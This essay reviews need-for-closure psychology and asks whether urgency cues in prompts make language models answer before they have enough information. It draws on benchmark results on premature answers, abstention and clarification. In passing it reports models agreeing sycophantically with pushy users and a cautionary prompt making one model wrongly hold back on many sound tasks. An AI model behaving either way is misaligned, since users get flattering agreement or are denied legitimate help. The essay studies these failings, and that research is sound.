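# Do pressure and urgency cues in prompts make language models commit too early?

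## The need for closure, and what it means for a language model to commit

In social psychology, the need for closure is the desire for any definite answer to a question rather than continued uncertainty. Time pressure strengthens this desire, and people who feel it tend to settle on an answer early and keep it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, get requests from people in a hurry and sometimes answer before they have the information they need. Researchers have only begun to test whether the hurry contributes to the early answers.

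Suppose a shop owner pastes a customer list into a chat window and writes, "Write a script that removes the duplicate customers." The script depends on whether duplicates are entries that share a name, an email address or a phone number, and on whether to keep the older entry or the newer one. The owner hasn't specified either. Now suppose the owner sends the same request but adds, "I need this in five minutes."

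The model could ask which field identifies a customer, or look through the list first and notice that some married couples share an email address. It could write a script that matches on email and state that assumption in the first line, or write two scripts and let the owner choose. It could also match on email without mentioning that there was a choice. The extra sentence implies that a round of questions would now inconvenience the owner more, but it doesn't clarify what a duplicate is or limit how much text the model may produce. So a model that asks less often when the user is in a hurry is not necessarily making a mistake. Any test of the effect needs a rule for when an answer comes too early, and that rule has to weigh the harm from a wrong script against the harm from waiting.

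### Kruglanski's theory

The social psychologist Kruglanski (2004), in *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, defines the need for closure as the desire for "a firm answer to a question, any firm answer", rather than confusion or ambiguity. For example, a college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score wants to know the score, whatever it is, while the applicant's mother wants to hear that it is high. Kruglanski calls the mother's wish a need for specific closure. Unlike the officer's wish, it biases her towards one conclusion.

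People can also want to avoid closure. A person who is asked which of two quarrelling friends is right may prefer to have no opinion, since any opinion could end a friendship. Others put off a judgment because they fear a serious mistake, or because they enjoy the problem and don't want it to end. Kruglanski places the wish for closure and the wish to avoid it at opposite ends of one scale, with most people in most situations somewhere in between.

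A strong need for closure has two effects, which Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, call the urgency tendency and the permanence tendency. The first is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, and it leads to seizing: settling quickly on the first answer that the available information allows. The second is the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible. It leads to freezing, which means holding to an answer already reached and discounting later evidence. ("Urgency" in this theory is something in the person who judges. The urgency in "I need this in five minutes" is in the request, and a model could react to it without having any inclination of its own.)

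In Kruglanski's theory, the need for closure can make people more or less open to persuasion, depending on whether they have already made up their minds. A person who badly wants an answer and has none will listen eagerly and may seize on whatever the next speaker suggests. Once they have a firm opinion, they freeze on it and become hard to persuade. In the shop owner's case, a script built on the first plausible reading of "duplicate" would look like seizing. Freezing could only show up later, if the owner mentioned the married couples and the model patched the script but kept matching by email. An experiment with only one question and one answer can't detect freezing.

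The need for closure is partly a stable trait and partly a state that situations bring on. Webster and Kruglanski (1994), in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure*, built a questionnaire for the trait that covers the desire for predictability, preference for order, discomfort with ambiguity, decisiveness and closed-mindedness. In Kruglanski's account, the need rises with the benefits of having an answer and the drawbacks of lacking one. A deadline makes an answer useful sooner. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom make further thinking unpleasant, which makes an answer that ends it more attractive. Fear of error can lower the need, and so can knowing that one will be held accountable for the decision.

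The distinction between trait and state roughly applies to language models. Some models answer unclear requests more readily than others regardless of wording, and this baseline resembles a trait. The increase caused by a hurried sentence resembles a state, and measuring it requires giving the model the same request with and without that sentence. If a model already answers nearly every unclear request, a hurried sentence can't raise that rate much.

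The theory's account of causes carries over less well to language models. It assumes that a noisy room and a tight deadline have the same effects because both work through the same motive, which Kruglanski acknowledges is a strong assumption. It may be true of people, but there's no particular reason to expect it of a language model, where a sentence about a deadline and a page of irrelevant text could change the output through unrelated mechanisms.

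### Commitment in a language model

A language model receives a prompt and writes its reply one token at a time. The prompt contains the user's request, any earlier conversation and any standing instructions from the developer. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 3.5 English characters on average for Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Many models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and developers can often limit its length. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it open files, run commands or send messages.

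A language model doesn't get tired, and it has no access to the time unless the prompt or a tool provides it. Committing early therefore has to mean committing early in a sequence of steps: after little reasoning, before opening the file that would settle the matter, or in the first reply when it would have been better to ask a question.

Either of two training stages could teach a language model to treat a hurried user differently. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which presumably includes a good deal written by and for people in a hurry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative replies, and the training makes the model more likely to produce replies like the ones they ranked higher.

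A model commits when it gives a definite answer or recommendation, or takes a definite action, instead of asking, checking, abstaining or escalating (passing the matter to someone better placed to handle it). Commitment is premature when the available information does not justify it, given the consequences of error and delay. This definition follows medical usage, where "premature closure" is the error of settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) applies the term to models in much the same way. It counts a reply as premature when the model gives an answer or clinical guidance although clarifying, abstaining, escalating or refusing would have been safer.

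Some replies are hard to classify as either committing or abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions that models should decline to answer outright, counts a reply to an underspecified request as abstaining if it asks for clarification or sets out several perspectives, but not if it gives a single answer with no disclaimer. The script with its assumption stated in the first line fits neither description well, because it gives the owner a finished product but also states what might be wrong with it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, allowed replies that both answer and ask to carry both labels. Something similar seems necessary here, since hurry might move a model from asking a question to stating an assumption, and a test with only two categories would record that as a complete loss of caution.

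Running the same request several times is a poor way to find out whether it was clear. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), researchers gave three coding models tasks with missing details and found that the models often misread a task the same way across repeated runs. Asking for clarification isn't always better. In *LHAW* (2026), graders judged that GPT-5.2 asked more than the task needed in 38% of the trials in which it questioned a simulated user.

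Researchers can test whether a model commits too early without settling whether it wants anything, which is disputed. The philosopher Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers this and more demanding theories, and concludes that language agents can have beliefs and desires on almost all of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Researchers on either side could run the same experiment on the shop owner's request and agree on how many replies asked a question.

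A more practical worry is that psychological words imply a mechanism. The experiments in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggest that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behavior well, but the paper also warns against assuming that models form beliefs or respond to evidence as people do. "The model seized on the first reading" can be a fair description of a transcript, but it is not evidence that the model is averse to uncertainty. Behavior is a safer measure than self-report even for people, since on Kruglanski's account the need for closure works outside awareness, and someone who has cut their thinking short will usually feel that they thought for about the right amount of time.

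### Four kinds of urgency

Studies of models under "time pressure" have used at least four different things, and results from one need not hold for another.

Urgency wording conveys hurry without changing the task or the time or tokens available. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) used exam-style questions with added sentences in which the user claimed to be "in a big hurry" and asked for a quick answer. The claim describes the user, but the request is an instruction, and a model that shortens its reply may just be following that instruction.

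A stated deadline is a time limit or countdown included in the model's prompt. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Some pairs saw the total time only at the start, while others also saw the time remaining at every turn. Both groups had the same limits, and the software ended the negotiation when time ran out.

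That enforcement also makes it a binding limit, meaning a limit on time, turns or tokens that actually takes effect. A prompt can state a deadline that nobody enforces, as the shop owner's probably does, and a system can enforce a limit that the prompt never mentions. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) gives an example of an unstated limit. In its simulated laboratory, a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the system rejects the sample by default if the answer comes late. One study collected answers to prompts that allowed 60 seconds, then scored those same answers against a limit of 2.1 seconds. The model never saw the shorter limit, so it could not have reacted to it, but the system still rejected good samples that the model had accepted when given its full time. The limit had cut off the model's slower answers, which someone looking only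 at the final actions could mistake for haste under pressure.

Urgency can also come from the task itself, as when a patient describes chest pain, even if the user is in no hurry. Handler and colleagues compared two groups of health questions that lacked needed context. Across five models, the rate of premature answers averaged 81% on questions with no obvious sign of danger and 19% on urgent ones. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to urgency alone, but it doesn't support the idea that an emergency in the text makes models commit too early. A model can respond quickly to an emergency without committing to a diagnosis, for example by telling the user to call an ambulance.

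### Error, brevity, overconfidence and agreement

Premature commitment is easy to confuse with several other failings, and a study can measure one of them while seeming to measure another.

If the owner had written "match on email" and the script matched on names, that would be an error but not a premature commitment, since the model had all the information it needed. A model can also commit prematurely and be right, as when it picks email for no good reason and email is what the owner had in mind. Measuring accuracy alone will miss such cases.

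The length of a reply doesn't show whether the model has committed. The five-word reply "Which field identifies a customer?" commits to nothing, whereas a model can commit in the first line of a three-page reply and use the rest to explain the code. Wang and colleagues found that models wrote less for hurried users while largely keeping their accuracy, which shows that urgency wording has some effect. However, their questions had settled answers and gave the models no reason to ask for more information.

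Overconfidence means claiming or assigning a higher probability of being right than the record supports, as when a model reports 95% certainty on answers of which 60% are correct. In people it tends to accompany early closure. Kruglanski expects those with a high need for closure to feel especially sure of judgments that rest on a shallow search. But a model can commit while expressing doubt ("this may be the wrong field, but here is the script"). Su and Cardie found that models often labelled a question ambiguous when asked to judge it, but answered it directly when asked the question itself. Better-calibrated confidence might not stop models from directly answering questions they can identify as ambiguous.

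Sycophancy, the AI research term for agreeing with the user, is the hardest of these to keep separate because it also involves "pressure". The owner writes, "Duplicates are just people with the same name, right?", and the model says yes, although the list shows two people called Maria Lopez at different addresses. This resembles the mother's need for a specific closure more than the admissions officer's need for any closure. *Motivated Thinking*, a survey chapter, makes the same distinction between people who want a particular conclusion and people who want a clear decision of any kind. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measured how often eight models adopted an answer that the user kept pushing. They did so 15.0% of the time after plain repetition and 13.2% after emotional appeals, so the more forceful wording added nothing. Neither figure measures what models do when the user is rushed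 and has no answer in mind.

Sometimes the user makes the premature decision and the model approves it. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports tests in which an office worker with about 500 followers and six months' savings announces a plan to quit and write full-time, and wants to hear that it will be fine. Five of six models endorsed such decisions more often when the message expressed emotion, with the facts unchanged. Testing whether the model itself commits too early would require prompts in which the user is pressed for time but favours no particular answer.

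## What time pressure does to human judgment

Research on time pressure and the need for closure grew out of Kruglanski and Freund's *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983), which reported three experiments with Israeli students. They studied three seemingly unrelated errors: giving too much weight to first impressions, judging people by their ethnic group, and staying too close to a starting number. Kruglanski and Freund suspected that freezing caused all three, in which case anything that makes people freeze should make all three worse.

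They predicted that time pressure would enlarge each error and that fear of being evaluated would shrink it. They also expected time pressure to matter more among people who feared evaluation, presumably because the others would settle on a judgment early anyway. The participants were 200 high school students and 144 women training as teachers, of Ashkenazi or Sephardi origin. Some faced time pressure, some expected their judgments to be evaluated, some had both, and some had neither.

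### First impressions, essay grades and odds

The first experiment tested the primacy effect, the tendency for early information about a person to count for more than later information. For example, people usually think better of someone described as "fun, witty, and vicious" than of someone described as "vicious, witty, and fun" (Sullivan, 2019, *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*). According to Kruglanski, the effect in the 1983 experiment grew with time pressure and shrank when participants expected to answer for their judgments.

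In the second experiment, teacher trainees all graded the same composition by an eighth-grader. For some, the author's name was Blumenthal, which suggests an Ashkenazi family (from Europe), and for others it was Aboutbul, which suggests a Sephardi family (from the Middle East or North Africa). Ashkenazi Jews were stereotyped in Israel as having more academic ability. Trainees generally gave the composition 17 fewer points out of 100 when the author's name was Aboutbul. The name affected grades more under time pressure, and the gap disappeared among trainees who had no time pressure and expected to be evaluated.

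The third experiment was about odds. If an event has a 90% chance of happening on each try, the probability that it happens seven times in a row is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If an event has a 10% chance on each try, the probability that it happens at least once in seven tries is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. People tend to overestimate the first probability and underestimate the second. One explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the 90% or the 10% and don't adjust far enough.

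Participants chose the likelier event from pairs that each contained a simple event and a compound one. They overestimated the likelihood of some compound events and underestimated that of others. Time pressure generally made both errors larger, and expecting to be evaluated made them smaller. Because the errors run in opposite directions, time pressure can't simply have made people more optimistic or more pessimistic. It seems to have kept their estimates closer to the number they started from.

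### Replications

Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (1985), in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, repeated the first-impression experiment three times, changing how they induced the need for structure (their term at the time) and the fear of error. In the first version, they raised the need for structure without time pressure, by asking for one overall judgment of a person instead of judgments on several dimensions. They raised the fear of error by pointing out that a mistake could harm the person being judged. The second version kept the warning about harm but went back to time pressure, and the third combined the request for one overall judgment with the prospect of evaluation. The primacy effect changed as predicted in all three.

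The version without time pressure is the most informative because it suggests that things other than a shortage of time also strengthen first impressions. But asking participants to judge someone's honesty, warmth and competence separately changes the task as well as the need for structure, because participants may go back through the description to answer, whatever their motives.

Kruglanski lists several later experiments that also found a stronger primacy effect under a high need for closure, including one with students tired from a long exam (*On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired*), but he co-authored all of them. Other groups have found related effects on other judgments. He also describes a study by Jamieson and Zanna whose participants already held negative stereotypes about women in management. Under time pressure, they were more likely to mark down a woman's résumé, although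 pretests had shown the men's and women's résumés to be essentially equivalent.

Chiu and colleagues gave Chinese and American participants a story in which either a single bull or a whole herd breaks out of an enclosure and hits a farmer. Under little time pressure, the two groups explained the accident similarly. Under high time pressure, the Americans put more weight on the animal's character when one bull had escaped, and the Chinese participants did so when the herd had. Earlier work had found that Americans tend to explain events by the traits of individuals and Chinese people by the traits of groups. Time pressure seems to have strengthened whichever kind of explanation came to mind first. If language models behave similarly, a hurried request should push a model further towards the reading it already favors, which will differ by model and task.

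The primacy effect looks weaker than its fame suggests. Sullivan found only a small effect, and no evidence that it arises because listeners expect speakers to put the most important information first. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in a catalogue of replication attempts, lists three replications of the 1946 Solomon Asch study that made the effect famous. Two had mixed results and one failed, though the failure concerned the special importance of warmth, not the order of traits. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports preregistered analyses, with methods fixed in advance, of judgments about people's actual behavior. Overall impressions were more strongly associated with behavior in later situations than in earlier ones. Early information may therefore carry more weight when people read a short description, which is closer to a prompt,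 than when they watch someone.

The evidence that time pressure strengthens first impressions is moderate at best. The results are consistent, but most come from one group of researchers and concern a small effect. The broader claim that hurried people rely more on whatever comes to mind first has support from more research groups and across more kinds of judgment.

### Unwilling or unable to think further?

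None of this shows why hurry has this effect. Someone with ten seconds to judge a stranger may not want to think further, or may want to but be unable to. Kruglanski's theory is mainly about the first possibility, but a time limit can cause either.

Roets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2008), in *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, used a task that measures effort and accuracy separately. A digit from 1 to 6 appeared on a screen for 20 to 50 milliseconds, with a row of "&" symbols covering it before and after. Participants could press a key to see the digit again as often as they liked before naming it. The number of looks was the measure of effort.

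The experiment had 84 students in four groups. The control group got no instructions about speed or accuracy. The time-pressure group was told to answer as fast as possible and, whenever they took more than five seconds, saw a message asking them to respond faster. A third group worked while a dull tone played. Students in the fourth group expected to be placed in a "skilled" or a "weak and unskilled" group, depending on how many digits they got right.

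Control students asked for more looks as the display time fell from 50 to 30 milliseconds, then for fewer at 20, when the task was close to impossible. The students who expected an evaluation followed much the same pattern. Those under time pressure or noise took about the same number of looks however hard the digit was to see. Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, the doctoral thesis that contains a longer account of the experiment, gives the share of correct answers:

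| Group | 50 ms | 40 ms | 30 ms | 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 93% | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| Time pressure | 84% | 67% | 41% | 17% |
| Noise | 80% | 65% | 48% | 25% |
| Expected evaluation | 91% | 72% | 51% | 21% |

Guessing would give about 17% accuracy. At the two easier levels, time pressure and noise were both associated with lower accuracy, although the time pressure differences were only marginally significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Expecting an evaluation did not improve accuracy at these levels.

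The 37 control students also filled in a need-for-closure questionnaire. At 30 milliseconds, the half with low scores took 4.5 looks on average and the half with high scores took 3.3, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. A high score therefore went with less effort and no clear loss of accuracy, whereas time pressure and noise reduced both. Roets calls this the "double effect" of the manipulations. On this account, time pressure and noise make people less willing to gather information, as the trait does, but they also use up mental capacity, and this loss of capacity lowers accuracy.

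This is a sensible reading of the data, but the data are thin. The control group had 37 of the 84 students, so the other three groups averaged fewer than 16 each. A comparison between two halves of a group of 37 could easily miss a modest difference in accuracy. In an earlier experiment with the same task, the number of looks had no significant correlation with accuracy, so the task was badly suited to showing any harm from a lack of effort. A simpler explanation for the time-pressure group's behavior is that the students took fewer looks because the instructions told them to be quick, although this doesn't explain the noise group's behavior.

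The motive is easier to see in experiments that don't limit people's time. Kruglanski describes one by Donna Webster in which participants heard a speech against student exchange programs and judged what the speaker really thought. People tend to assume that speakers believe what they say, even when someone else has assigned the position. Webster varied how tedious the judging task seemed by leading some participants to expect a comedy video afterward and others a lecture on multivariate statistics. Compared with a control group, participants expecting the comedy attributed the speech more to the speaker's own attitude, and those expecting the lecture did so less.

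In a later experiment, Webster first suggested to participants that people in psychology studies often say what the experimenter wants to hear. Participants then read an essay by someone whose known views already explained its content. This time, those given the tedious task put more weight on pressure from the experimenter. As with the bull and the herd, people with a stronger need for closure favored the first explanation available to them.

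Mayseless and Kruglanski also increased participants' need for closure without imposing a time limit. They showed people enlarged photographs of everyday objects, such as a comb or a toothbrush, taken from unusual angles, and asked them to list as many guesses as possible about what each object was. Participants told that intelligent people hold clear-cut opinions listed fewer possibilities than a control group, while those told that intelligence goes with correct visual recognition listed more.

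*Two routes to closure* (Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek, 2014) describes an earlier study that compared a time limit with instructions that praised quick strategies, using a task about social relations. The time limit led to more mistakes when the decisive information came late, apparently because people stopped reasoning too soon. The instructions mainly made people rely on information that fitted what they already believed, and their effect depended less on when the information arrived.

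This distinction matters for language models because "I need this in five minutes" doesn't reduce a model's capacity. Human errors caused by lost capacity are therefore a better guide to what might happen under a binding limit than to what urgency wording might do. Experiments like Webster's are closer to urgency wording, but their effects depend on a motive that a language model may not have.

### The dispute over the questionnaire

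The argument for a double effect assumes that the need-for-closure questionnaire measures motivation alone. Psychologists have argued since 1997 about whether the original version did. That version combines five facets into a single score, on the theory that all five express one need. Neuberg, Judice and West objected that the facets don't all correlate positively and that the questionnaire measures at least two things, decisiveness and a preference for structure, with the latter covering the other four facets. They suggested that decisiveness corresponds to seizing and the preference for structure to freezing, in which case a single score combines two separate processes.

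Kruglanski and colleagues replied that this was "purely speculative" and called the critique "psychometric nay-saying". Later studies in the United States, Europe and South Korea were inconclusive about whether there was one factor or two. But Roets reports that decisiveness repeatedly appeared as a separate dimension and correlated negatively with the other four facets.

Roets argues that the problem is mostly the wording of the questions. One decisiveness item asks whether people usually see "the one best solution very quickly". Someone might agree because they are good at solving problems, while someone who hates uncertainty might disagree because they find decisions hard. Roets wrote new items about the wish to decide quickly and tested both sets in a study of students' social attitudes. Higher scores on the original items went with slightly less racism (an effect of −0.21), and higher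 scores on the new items went with slightly more (+0.21). The other facets also went with more racism, so the new items fit better with the rest of the questionnaire. The digit experiment also used the new items, which makes its trait result easier to interpret than results from the original version.

A similar confusion could arise with language models. If a model rarely asks for clarification, that alone doesn't show whether it is bad at noticing what is missing or good at working out what the user probably meant.

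### When the need for closure leads to more thinking

Wanting an answer can lead people to search more before deciding if they have nothing to base one on. *When the Need for Closure Promotes Complex Cognition* (Strojny, Kossowska and Strojny, 2016) reviews several such findings. In one study, participants had to work out who had made a drawing. Those with a high need for closure searched harder than others when they had no good reason for an initial guess. In consumer studies, a high need for closure reduced the search for information only among people who knew the product and already had an opinion about it. When choosing between two unfamiliar brands, people with a high need for closure looked for more information.

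These results fit the theory, because people can't seize on an answer until they have one. They also suggest that, if models behave like people, urgency should do the most harm when a request has an obvious but wrong reading. When no reading is obvious, a stronger need for closure could even lead a model to ask more questions.

A need for closure may also help people ignore distractions. Kossowska and colleagues tested students in Kraków on the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a word's ink, which may differ from the color the word spells. To raise the need for closure, they told some students that the tasks had a maximum time, without saying how much was left, and told others that people with high IQs respond quickly. They told the comparison groups to work carefully. A mismatch between word and ink slowed the high-closure groups by 123 milliseconds and the comparison groups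 by 166, with no loss of accuracy.

The result is tentative. The difference in slowing was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two manipulations. There was also no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the instructions to hurry helped or the instructions to be careful interfered. And ignoring a distracting word is much simpler than deciding whether a request is missing something, where the detail that looks like a distraction may be the one that matters.

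### Time limits and felt pressure

A time limit doesn't necessarily create time pressure, since someone with an hour for a ten-minute job probably doesn't feel rushed. People may also feel rushed without a limit, such as when a manager is waiting at the door. The digit experiment set no time limit for a single answer and only told participants to be quick, with a reminder after five seconds.

In two studies reported in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (De Dreu, 2003), high time pressure affected how negotiators processed information by raising their need for closure. This finding supports Kruglanski's theory with evidence from another researcher. It also implies that a time limit should influence people's thinking much less if it doesn't change their need for closure.

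Experimenters therefore need to check that their manipulation worked. Webster asked participants how important it was to them to reach a judgment quickly. Speed alone is a poor check. In a study Kruglanski describes, Chinese and American participants judged whether two co-workers had divided a bonus fairly. Those who answered quickly followed their own culture's norm more closely, and he takes their speed as a sign that they may have had a high need for closure. They could also have been quick because the norm made the answer obvious. A second study found a similar pattern with the questionnaire, which makes his interpretation more plausible.

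A check like Webster's would be hard to use on a language model. A researcher can ask a model how rushed it is, but the reply may only repeat the deadline in the prompt.

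## When a model's answer comes too early, and how often that happens without pressure

The shop owner who needs a script in five minutes might prefer an immediate guess to a clarifying question. Whether the guess is premature depends on how likely it is to be right and how much harm a wrong script or a delay would do. A short calculation turns these factors into a rule for when to answer. Applying the rule to real models is harder, because a rise in early answers can have two causes that look alike in the data. A model may need less confidence before it answers, or it may have become worse at telling which questions it can answer. Models commit too early even when nobody hurries them, so measuring the effect of urgency requires knowing how often they do so without it.

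### When to answer and when to ask

Let a right answer be worth 1 and let a wrong one cost L. If L is 4, a wrong script does four times as much harm as a right one does good. A model that answers immediately, and is right with probability p, achieves on average

p − (1 − p)L = p(1 + L) − L.

If the model asks a question first, its chance of being right rises to q, but the delay costs d. The average result is then q(1 + L) − L − d. Answering immediately gives the better result when

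p > q − d/(1 + L).

The model can also decline to answer, which counts as 0 here. Answering beats declining only if p(1 + L) − L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). The answering threshold is the higher of these two values.

Suppose that L is 4 and that a question would raise the chance of a right answer to 0.95. If the delay costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.1/5 = 0.93. If the delay costs 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.85. Each choice is then worth, on average:

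| Choice | Delay costs 0.1 | Delay costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now, 90% likely to be right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer now, 70% likely to be right | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Ask first | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

A model that is 90% likely to be right should ask when delay does little harm and answer when the user is really in a hurry. At 70%, answering is premature in both cases, since even declining would be better. More urgency doesn't change this, because once the penalty for delay exceeds 0.75, asking is worse than declining, and the threshold for answering stays at 80%.

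The floor of 0.8 applies only if declining loses the owner nothing. If the owner loses 0.5 whenever no script arrives, the floor drops to 0.7. A script that states its assumption in the first line lets the owner catch the mistake before running it, which might reduce L, the loss from a wrong answer, from 4 to 1. With a loss of 0.5 from delay, the threshold is then 0.95 − 0.5/2 = 0.70, so the guess that was premature in the table now does as well as asking. This is another reason to record stated assumptions separately from silent guesses.

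Parts of this rule appear in other papers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes and no points for "I don't know". A confidence target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, which is the floor in the example. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent asks a question only when the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people similarly ask for clarification when their best available action could turn out much worse than what they would do with full information.

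"I need this in five minutes" raises the likely value of d and normally leaves p, q and L unchanged, so a researcher who only counted the model's questions could mistake good judgment for a fault. Researchers can avoid this by stating the penalties in the prompt, or by giving the model questions that have no right answer, so that answering is a mistake however harmful the delay. Several studies below take the second approach.

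### A lower threshold or worse discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to separate the two causes of early answers. It assumes that each question gives the model some degree of evidence that the question is answerable, and that the model answers when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination is how far apart answerable and unanswerable questions lie on this scale. The usual measure is d′ (pronounced "d-prime" and unrelated to the delay cost d):

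d′ = z(share of answerable questions answered) − z(share of unanswerable questions answered).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A second number, c, locates the threshold and is the negative of the average of the same two z values. A more negative c means the model answers more readily.

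The figures in this table are invented:

| Condition | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | −1.08 |
| Hurry, lower threshold | 98% | 82% | 1.14 | −1.48 |
| Hurry, worse discrimination | 90% | 82% | 0.37 | −1.10 |

In both hurried conditions, the model answers 12 percentage points more of the questions it should have left alone, so an experiment with only unanswerable questions would give the same result for both. When the threshold drops, the model answers more of the answerable questions too and d′ barely changes, whereas worse discrimination makes it start to decline some of them. A lower threshold may be reasonable when delay does more harm, but worse discrimination doesn't help a hurried user.

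Real models differ in both respects. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of agent tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or a tool that fails. The models handled 81% of the sound tasks correctly and 59% of the altered ones. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished sound from altered tasks almost equally well (d′ of 1.78 and 1.73), but GPT-5.5 was much more ready to act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that had nearly equal accuracy, about 65%, on a benchmark about when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

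Dong and colleagues also showed that the threshold for acting can move without a significant change in discrimination. They shifted the internal activations of copies of four models towards acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The retrained models acted more readily. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been too cautious and fell where it had been too ready to act.

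Wording can also shift the threshold. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check each request carefully and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 then stopped correctly on 93% of the altered tasks, up from 79%, but it also wrongly held back on 41% of the sound ones, up from 19%. Its d′ hardly changed. For Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the instruction also improved discrimination, raising d′ from 1.49 to 1.90 and from 1.32 to 1.80. But it told the models what to look for, because it listed the kinds of trouble in the benchmark. A milder sentence that only permitted questions made DeepSeek more cautious but left its d′ almost unchanged, at 1.35. An urgent sentence might do the reverse and make models less cautious, which the experiments on urgency wording need to test.

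### Exam questions with no right answer

The most direct measurements of premature commitment without pressure come from Handler and colleagues. Between November 2025 and April 2026, they tested five models on MedQA, which has questions in the style of US medical licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which draws on questions from medical schools across Africa. They removed the correct option from half of the 990 questions and mixed these with the intact ones. The models could choose an option or abstain, and were told to abstain if no option was appropriate. The researchers counted it as false action when a model chose an option on a question without a correct one.

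Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended questions from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. In addition, they tested "adversarial" requests that physicians designed to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of premature answers under the standard prompt and then under a safety prompt. The exam columns cover only the questions with no correct option.

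| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | Adversarial requests | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 77 → 62 | 34 → 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 74 → 54 | 21 → 16 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 90 → 76 | 24 → 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 91 → 82 | 45 → 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 59 → 51 | 25 → 19 |

Under the standard prompt, the models chose an answer to about 70% of the exam questions that had no correct option. This may somewhat overstate the problem, because exam questions almost always have a correct answer and the instructions asked for the best one. If a question asks for the most appropriate next step, one of the remaining options is still more appropriate than the rest, even if it would be marked wrong on the exam.

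How readily a model commits compared with the others depends on the format. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of false action on both exams but the lowest rate of premature answers to adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the exams but was worse than three of the others on HealthBench. An effect of urgency on exam questions therefore might not carry over to conversations.

The safety prompt for the exams told models that they "MUST abstain" unless highly confident that an option was clearly correct, and that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. With this prompt, false action fell to about 48% on average. False action fell most for Grok 3, but it also got fewer of the intact questions right. For the other four models, false action fell by about 18 points, while accuracy on intact questions fell by only 1 point on average.

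A higher threshold for answering could produce much the same result, including the small loss of accuracy, without any improvement in discrimination. For example, a model might answer 98% of the intact questions and 70% of the altered ones. If its threshold rises enough to bring the 70% down to 52%, with discrimination unchanged, it will still answer about 94% of the intact questions. Some of the answers it gives up would have been wrong, so its accuracy would fall by less than 4 points. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need the share of intact questions that a model answers at all, as well as the share it gets right.

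The instruction also changed the task, because telling a model that it is always safer to abstain than to guess amounts to telling it that L is large. A model that then abstains more often is partly following a new instruction about how seriously to treat mistakes. A hurried sentence gives information about d instead, so the size of the safety prompt's effect is a poor guide to the size of any urgency effect.

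### Patients who leave something out

The HealthBench test used 861 questions. In 361, the patient left out context that a physician would want. Physicians had tagged 181 of these as low-risk and 180 as potentially urgent. Another 250 contained enough information to answer, and the other 250 called for hedging or a clarifying question. With the standard prompt, the five models answered prematurely 30% of the time on average across all 861 questions.

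The gap between low-risk and urgent questions described earlier appeared in every model, with premature-reply rates of 73% to 96% on the low-risk questions and 5% to 36% on the urgent ones. But the two groups had different scoring rules. On a low-risk question, a reply was premature if it answered without asking for clarification. On an urgent question, it was premature if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A reply that recommends immediate care passes the urgent test even if it asks nothing. The gap therefore doesn't show that models are better at detecting missing information when the text describes danger. They may respond correctly to the danger without detecting any more of the missing information.

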